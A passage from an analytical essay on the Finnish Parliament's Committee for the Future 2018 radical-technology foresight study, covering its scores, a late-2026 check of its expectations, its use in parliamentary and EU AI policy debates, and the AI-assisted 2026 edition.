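| Freedom and democracy | ++/−− | ++/−− | ++/−−− |

The report expected automation to help productivity, resources and the regions most, and to do the most harm to employment, incomes and the trade balance. The full slide shows the same contrast across its 20 shifts. For resource efficiency, plus signs outnumber minus signs in 17 shifts. For income gaps and unemployment, there are more plus signs in only six shifts and more minus signs in eight. Linturi and Kuusi seem to have been much more confident that Finland would become more efficient than that it would become more equal.

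*Societal Transformation 2018–2037* defines the goal of the work and income network as securing a good life for oneself and one's family by doing things that suit one's skills and feel worthwhile. This definition is unusual because it doesn't mention a wage, and a salaried job is only one way to meet the goal. In his slides, Linturi lists the costs of production, transactions and searching among the ways technology changes work. If finding and paying someone for a single task becomes cheap, a client has less reason to employ permanent staff. A household that produces some of its own energy, food and goods also needs less income. Together these changes lead to the challenger regime of cooperation, self-sufficiency and very small businesses.

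In its foreword to Linturi's 2021 study, the committee called the shift in work and income the most controversial of the 20 for sustainable development. It argued that people who rely less on jobs and tax-funded safety nets have less direct reason to care about common interests and shared rules. Taxes would also be harder to collect, since local production makes evasion easier. The slide nevertheless presents a fairly hopeful view of the shift's possible effect on income gaps. This is hard to reconcile with the three minus signs for automation in the same row, unless the people who lose their jobs own some of the machines or can use them cheaply.

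The challenger regime for power structures is roughly that the people affected by an issue decide on it, wherever they live. Six of the ten aims have three minus signs for this shift, more than for any other, and four of those six also have three plus signs. Linturi evidently thought this change could turn out very well or very badly. The 20 points for neural networks in this network could therefore reflect better-informed citizens or much stronger control over them.

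The dangers of AI in Linturi's restated transport visions are mostly practical. When a driverless car meets an unfamiliar situation, a human operator helps it, and Linturi assumed that one operator could handle about 100 cars. Criminals could use delivery robots to carry explosives, so someone has to monitor the robots. He deliberately left out technological catastrophes, such as nuclear war, although he noted that many new technologies make them possible. Because the visions are optimistic by design, they are a poor guide to the worst that advanced AI could do.

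### Five expectations in late 2026

Eleven years remain until 2037, and the 10 years that Linturi allowed for early operation are not quite over. Some of the technologies have already advanced a long way, but that does not show that the regimes have changed.

**Driverless transport** is in early operation. Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China sell rides in cars with no driver. Linturi's technical condition was only that the cars manage standard routes in their own area, with remote help when needed. He expected shared vehicles to drastically reduce the number of passenger cars and free most of the land now used for parking. Nothing like this has happened in Finland, where people still travel mainly in cars they drive themselves.

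**AI doing remote work** has probably advanced the most. In 2018 Linturi and Kuusi placed "AI performing local work on global basis" at maturity level 4, a working prototype. Competing commercial AI products now write software, translate and answer customers, and demand for them is growing, which matches the report's level 7. But most Finns who work still have an employer. The leading AI systems also run in the data centres of a few large companies, whereas the report expected the challenger regime for automation to be decentralised.

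**Solar power and batteries** were already at level 7 in 2018, so their further growth was among the safer expectations. Finland has moved away from fossil electricity, but much of the change came from large wind farms and Olkiluoto 3, a nuclear reactor that began regular production in 2023. Because both feed the main grid, Finland has made more progress towards clean energy than towards the local production and storage that Linturi and Kuusi described.

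**Indoor farming** has had the clearest setbacks. Several of the best-funded firms have failed. The American companies AeroFarms and Plenty filed for bankruptcy protection in 2023 and 2025, and Bowery Farming closed in 2024. Such farms mostly sell salad greens, but Linturi expected far more from them. He thought continuous indoor production could cut the farmland needed for food crops by 70–90%, even counting the land for solar panels, if lamps, crop varieties and electricity prices all improved. Cheap electricity is the hardest of these conditions to meet in a Finnish winter.

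Virtual reality works and is on sale, but headsets remain niche compared with phones. Remote work spread widely after 2020, mostly through video calls on ordinary screens. People got much of the benefit that Linturi and Kuusi expected from virtual meeting places while staying within the dominant regime of telephone and internet.

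## How the report was presented, used and followed up

The committee launched the report in parliament on 18 April 2018, with slides by Linturi on the method, the ranking and the 20 shifts. The two politicians most closely involved were Ville Vähämäki of the Finns Party, who chaired the steering group, and Merja Mäkisalo-Ropponen, a Social Democrat and the committee's vice-chair.

The committee had reservations about the changes that Linturi and Kuusi described. It included them in the report and later quoted them in its preface to Ahlqvist's *Tulevaisuuden sosioteknisiä vastakkainasetteluja* (2019), a companion study of the social conflicts around new technology. The committee wrote that the technologies will advance worldwide whether Finns want them or not, but that regulation can alter the speed, direction and consequences of the change. It added that such a change never benefits everyone.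 Professions disappear, and property and infrastructure can lose their value, so many people who benefit from the present system have good reason to resist. The committee also cautioned that renewable energy and energy-saving technology may spread without reducing the world's use of non-renewable energy.

The committee therefore meant its policy recommendations to apply only if Finland wants to make the change faster and easier. For the same reason, a high ranking does not in itself justify public funding. Whether to speed up or slow down the change was a question of values that deserved as much thought, and the committee called the importance of debating it one of the report's central results. That seems overstated, because the scoring leaves values out and most of the legislative objectives are meant to make adoption easier. The report gives little guidance on how to slow down a change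 such as driverless transport.

### The opinion on European AI policy

Six months later the Committee for the Future used the study as evidence in *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 5/2018 vp* (2018), its opinion on the European Commission's plan for AI in Europe. The committee adopted the opinion on 26 October and addressed it to the Grand Committee, which handles EU affairs for the Finnish Parliament. In it, the committee supports the Finnish government's position and adds points of its own.

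The committee counted three of the study's ten highest-ranked technologies as pure AI and four more as closely linked to it. It did not name them, but the three appear to be neural networks, AI performing local work and speech recognition. The other four are probably driverless vehicles, environment scanning, 3D modelling and the material scanner, which either use AI or supply it with data. The committee concluded that lawmakers cannot deal with AI in isolation and also need to follow robotics, 3D manufacturing, blockchain, photonics, augmented reality and gene technology, and to anticipate the combined effects.

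The advice is sensible, but the scores give it only limited support. Linturi and Kuusi scored each technology separately, so they did not measure the technologies' combined effects. The seven entries also overlap, especially the three tied to driverless transport. The count is good evidence that AI is common at the top of the list, but much weaker evidence about how the technologies interact.

The committee also drew on the study when it urged the EU to take account of blockchain, a way of keeping a shared record of transactions without a central bookkeeper, in carrying out the AI plan. It wrote that blockchain was the fastest riser in several networks, although it had not reached the list of leading technologies. A fast rise from a low starting point is a weak reason for such a priority. In February 2019 the committee went further and suggested that blockchain and cryptocurrencies could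 affect the economic system even more than AI. In late 2026 this looks like a poor guess, because AI now does a good deal of programming and office work, while blockchain is still used mainly for cryptocurrency.

The requests on transparency and ethics came mainly from the committee's hearings. Eleven experts appeared in person and eight sent written statements, but neither Linturi nor Kuusi was among them. Several of the experts' warnings concerned the power of algorithms. They said programmers can unintentionally build unfair assumptions into a system. AI works best where data is plentiful, so it may shift money from preventing crime and disease to treating them. It can also rank people by their productivity and risk from the first weak signals. The experts added that data is not the same as fact, which is easy to forget when an algorithm gives a driver or a specialist instructions.

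The Committee for the Future turned these concerns into four main requests:

- the EU should make AI transparent and tell users which factors, values and weightings lie behind its results;
- public authorities should not depend on opaque AI systems bought from elsewhere, so the EU needs its own expertise in algorithms;
- every EU project on AI should include an ethical assessment and an account of how it serves people's needs;
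- experiments with new technology need ethical assessment alongside them, and a system for turning the experience into legislation.

The committee justified the last request by admitting that important technologies were already in use while the laws to govern them were still being written, and that nobody, including lawmakers, clearly understood what cryptocurrencies, blockchain and "third-generation AI" were. It thought that experiments were the best anyone could do in that situation. It had published a 20-year forecast covering these technologies only six months earlier.

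### The study in the debate on the future of work

In 2018 the government gave parliament the second part of its report on the future, which dealt with changes in work. The Committee for the Future replied in *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2018 vp* (2018), which it completed on 27 February 2019 despite the year in its number. About a page of the reply is on Linturi and Kuusi's study and describes the leading technologies, the two kinds of regime and the networks where change would come fastest.

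The technologies in this summary are in a different order from the published ranking. Growth in computing power is fifth instead of 14th. Surroundings that respond to people's needs, probably the entry for the internet of things, are sixth instead of 20th, and face and emotion recognition is seventh instead of 22nd. DNA technology and solar panels are missing from the first eight. This order is close to a ranking by impact score without the maturity multiplier. The committee explained that quantum computing ranked high, despite its early stage, because it could speed up other technology. But it introduced the list as the technologies that would change the world most widely and fastest, and a ranking that leaves out maturity is a poor guide to how soon they would do so.

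A similar mistake seems to have affected the ranking of the networks. The committee told parliament to expect the greatest and fastest change in passenger transport, and slower change in energy, education and aids for people with disabilities. This order appears to come from comparing the 2013 and 2018 scores, and a network can rank low in that comparison because its technologies already scored well in 2013. Members who relied on the summary could easily have concluded that energy would change slowly, although the same document explained that the world needed to halve its carbon dioxide emissions by 2030.

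On 4 March 2019 parliament approved the committee's ten demands on the government. One was to develop the assessment of technology's ethics and social effects, for example through the national foresight network. Another was to investigate how platform work, blockchain and cryptocurrency affect the economy. The demand on ethics again came more from expert hearings than from the study.

No speaker named the study in the plenary debate that day, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Punkt i protokollet PR 169/2018 rd* (2019), and Vähämäki did not speak. Several members discussed the ethical side. Mäkisalo-Ropponen warned that a machine may end up using people if they do not know how and why it acts. Olli-Poika Parviainen of the Greens said that technology policy should not rest on wildly optimistic expectations and that the government's report was naive in places.

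One exchange suggests that the committee's forecasting had played little part in everyday politics. Sinuhe Wallinheimo, a member of the committee, asked why nobody had warned five to seven years earlier that Finland would run short of programmers. He thought the country had no body that could make such a forecast and should create one quickly. The committee had published its first report on radical technologies in that period, but its reports would not have answered his question, because a list of promising technologies or new professions does not show how many workers will be needed. Jari Lindström, the minister of employment, replied that a stronger role for the Committee for the Future might help, but he questioned whether anyone would believe its forecasts.

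At the committee's 25th anniversary meeting in November 2018, Speaker Paula Risikko called for better ways to use its findings in drafting laws. Mikko Kosonen, head of the innovation fund Sitra, suggested that every committee study the forecasts for its own field once a year. The committee used the study in its own arguments in both the opinion and the report on work, but neither document connects the study to a particular law or budget decision.

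### Ahlqvist's study of conflicts

Toni Ahlqvist, a co-author of the 2013 report, took up the questions of value that the committee had left for later. He used the material Linturi and Kuusi had gathered but wrote an independent study. His method, dialectical futures research, is based on the idea that a trend provokes a countertrend and that the tension between them produces something new. He borrowed the concept of a field, roughly an arena where people struggle over power and standing, from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Ahlqvist defined ten such fields of tension, including ubiquitous data, algorithmic control, alienation, citizenship and the political system.

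In its preface, the committee condensed the ten fields into 24 questions anyone can ask about a technology, such as who gets access to the information it produces, which resources gain or lose value and where, and what kinds of human contact it makes unnecessary. The committee applied the questions to one of Ahlqvist's examples, military drones that operators steer from an office on another continent. Such drones probably use less material than missiles and keep the attackers out of danger. They also leave the targets no chance to fight back against their attackers, and make killing an easier solution than negotiation. In civilian use, drones can carry medicine to remote areas and monitor forests.

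The 24 questions help identify who gains and who loses from a particular device, whereas the 2018 impact scores do not separate welcome effects from harmful ones. However, the questions give legislators little help in deciding which effects matter more. When the committee applied them to voice assistants, it found that the assistants pushed towards both extremes of several tensions at once: they bring people information while gathering information about them, and can either strengthen or weaken people's control over their own lives.

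Ahlqvist also differs from Linturi and Kuusi on a more basic point. They treat the goal of each network as lasting and technologies as rival ways of reaching it. Ahlqvist argues that technological systems not only serve people's natural needs but also shape needs and create new ones, which he considers deeply political. If he is right, a network's goal can change along with its technology, and one fixed set of values is not enough to fully compare the old regime with the new. The 2018 report comes close to this view in its challenger regime for existential meaning, where likes and participation replace work and position, since people hardly craved likes before platforms supplied them.

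Ahlqvist is equally critical of the belief that politics is now just rational administration and engineering-style optimisation, because it hides the underlying choice of values. A numerical ranking of technologies could encourage that belief, which makes the committee's reservations more useful. Ahlqvist deliberately took a one-sided, extreme position on the technological society to speculate about future conflicts, and his study is better for identifying possible conflicts than for judging how likely they are.

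### Use abroad and outside assessment

The European Commission had adapted an earlier version of the method before the English edition appeared in 2019. In 2016 the Commission invited tenders for a project based on the Finnish tool, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *The Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer*. The latest versions at the time were the English edition of the 2013 report and its 2016 update, so the project, known as RIBRI, was not based on the 2018 study. The Finnish Futures Research Centre at the University of Turku led the project, with the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI and the Romanian Institutul de Prospectiva as partners.

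RIBRI kept the basic design of 100 technologies, which it called radical innovation breakthroughs, and 20 value networks. It aimed to assess the effects for Europe as a whole and for individual EU countries. The Austrian Academy of Sciences dates the project to 2017–2018, though it ran into 2019. The Commission paid for this European version, which is good evidence that foresight specialists found the format useful, but not evidence about whether the Finnish forecasts were accurate.

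The OECD's interest is harder to judge. In the preface to Ahlqvist's study, the committee wrote that the OECD and the Commission's foresight unit had given good feedback and had used its methods and results. The committee gave no example of how the OECD had used them.

The 2022 journal article put the method before academic reviewers for the first time since the 2018 report. The reviewers could check how it described and justified the work. But Linturi, Kuusi and Vähämäki were among the article's authors, and no independent evaluation of the 2018 forecasts seems to have appeared.

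### The AI-assisted edition of 2026

After a pilot on humanoid robots in 2025, the committee published a complete new edition in 2026, covering the years to 2045. Linturi is again an author, but Kuusi is not. Björkroth and colleagues kept the outline of the method but sorted the technologies into 12 groups instead of ten. They described the networks as global, whereas the 2018 report used Finland as its example. They also emphasized bottlenecks more, meaning technical, economic or institutional obstacles that one technology may remove in several areas at once.

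The larger change is that AI systems, as well as people, now work with the material. The researchers used generative AI under explicit analytical constraints. They wrote descriptions of every technology and network as a common reference for gathering evidence and anticipating effects. The results fill an appendix of more than 2,000 pages, designed mainly for AI systems to read. Human readers can question a customised version of ChatGPT that Linturi built from the data, or load the same files into another AI model.

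This could help with the method's dependence on two scorers. With the evidence, reference descriptions and scoring criteria in a standard format, an outside group could have several AI models score the same technologies and publish how far they disagree. Large disagreements would show which scores to distrust, though agreement would not prove the scores right, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Björkroth and colleagues warn that the quality of the chatbot's answers varies by model, even with identical data and instructions.

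The arrangement is also slightly inconsistent with the committee's 2018 advice that public authorities should not rely on opaque AI from elsewhere. Linturi chose ChatGPT because it allowed free sharing of customised chatbots, and it is the AI service Finns use most. The open files reduce dependence on one company, but a member of parliament is unlikely to check a chatbot's answer against 2,000 pages.

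The new edition's two stated goals are to update the picture of technology and to test AI, not to review the 2018 forecasts. Readers can compare the two lists of technologies, but the groups, the evidence and the way of working have all changed, so a rise or fall between the lists would not show whether Linturi and Kuusi were right. To find out, someone who preferably had no part in the scoring would have to check each 2018 technology directly, as Linturi did for the first list in 2016.
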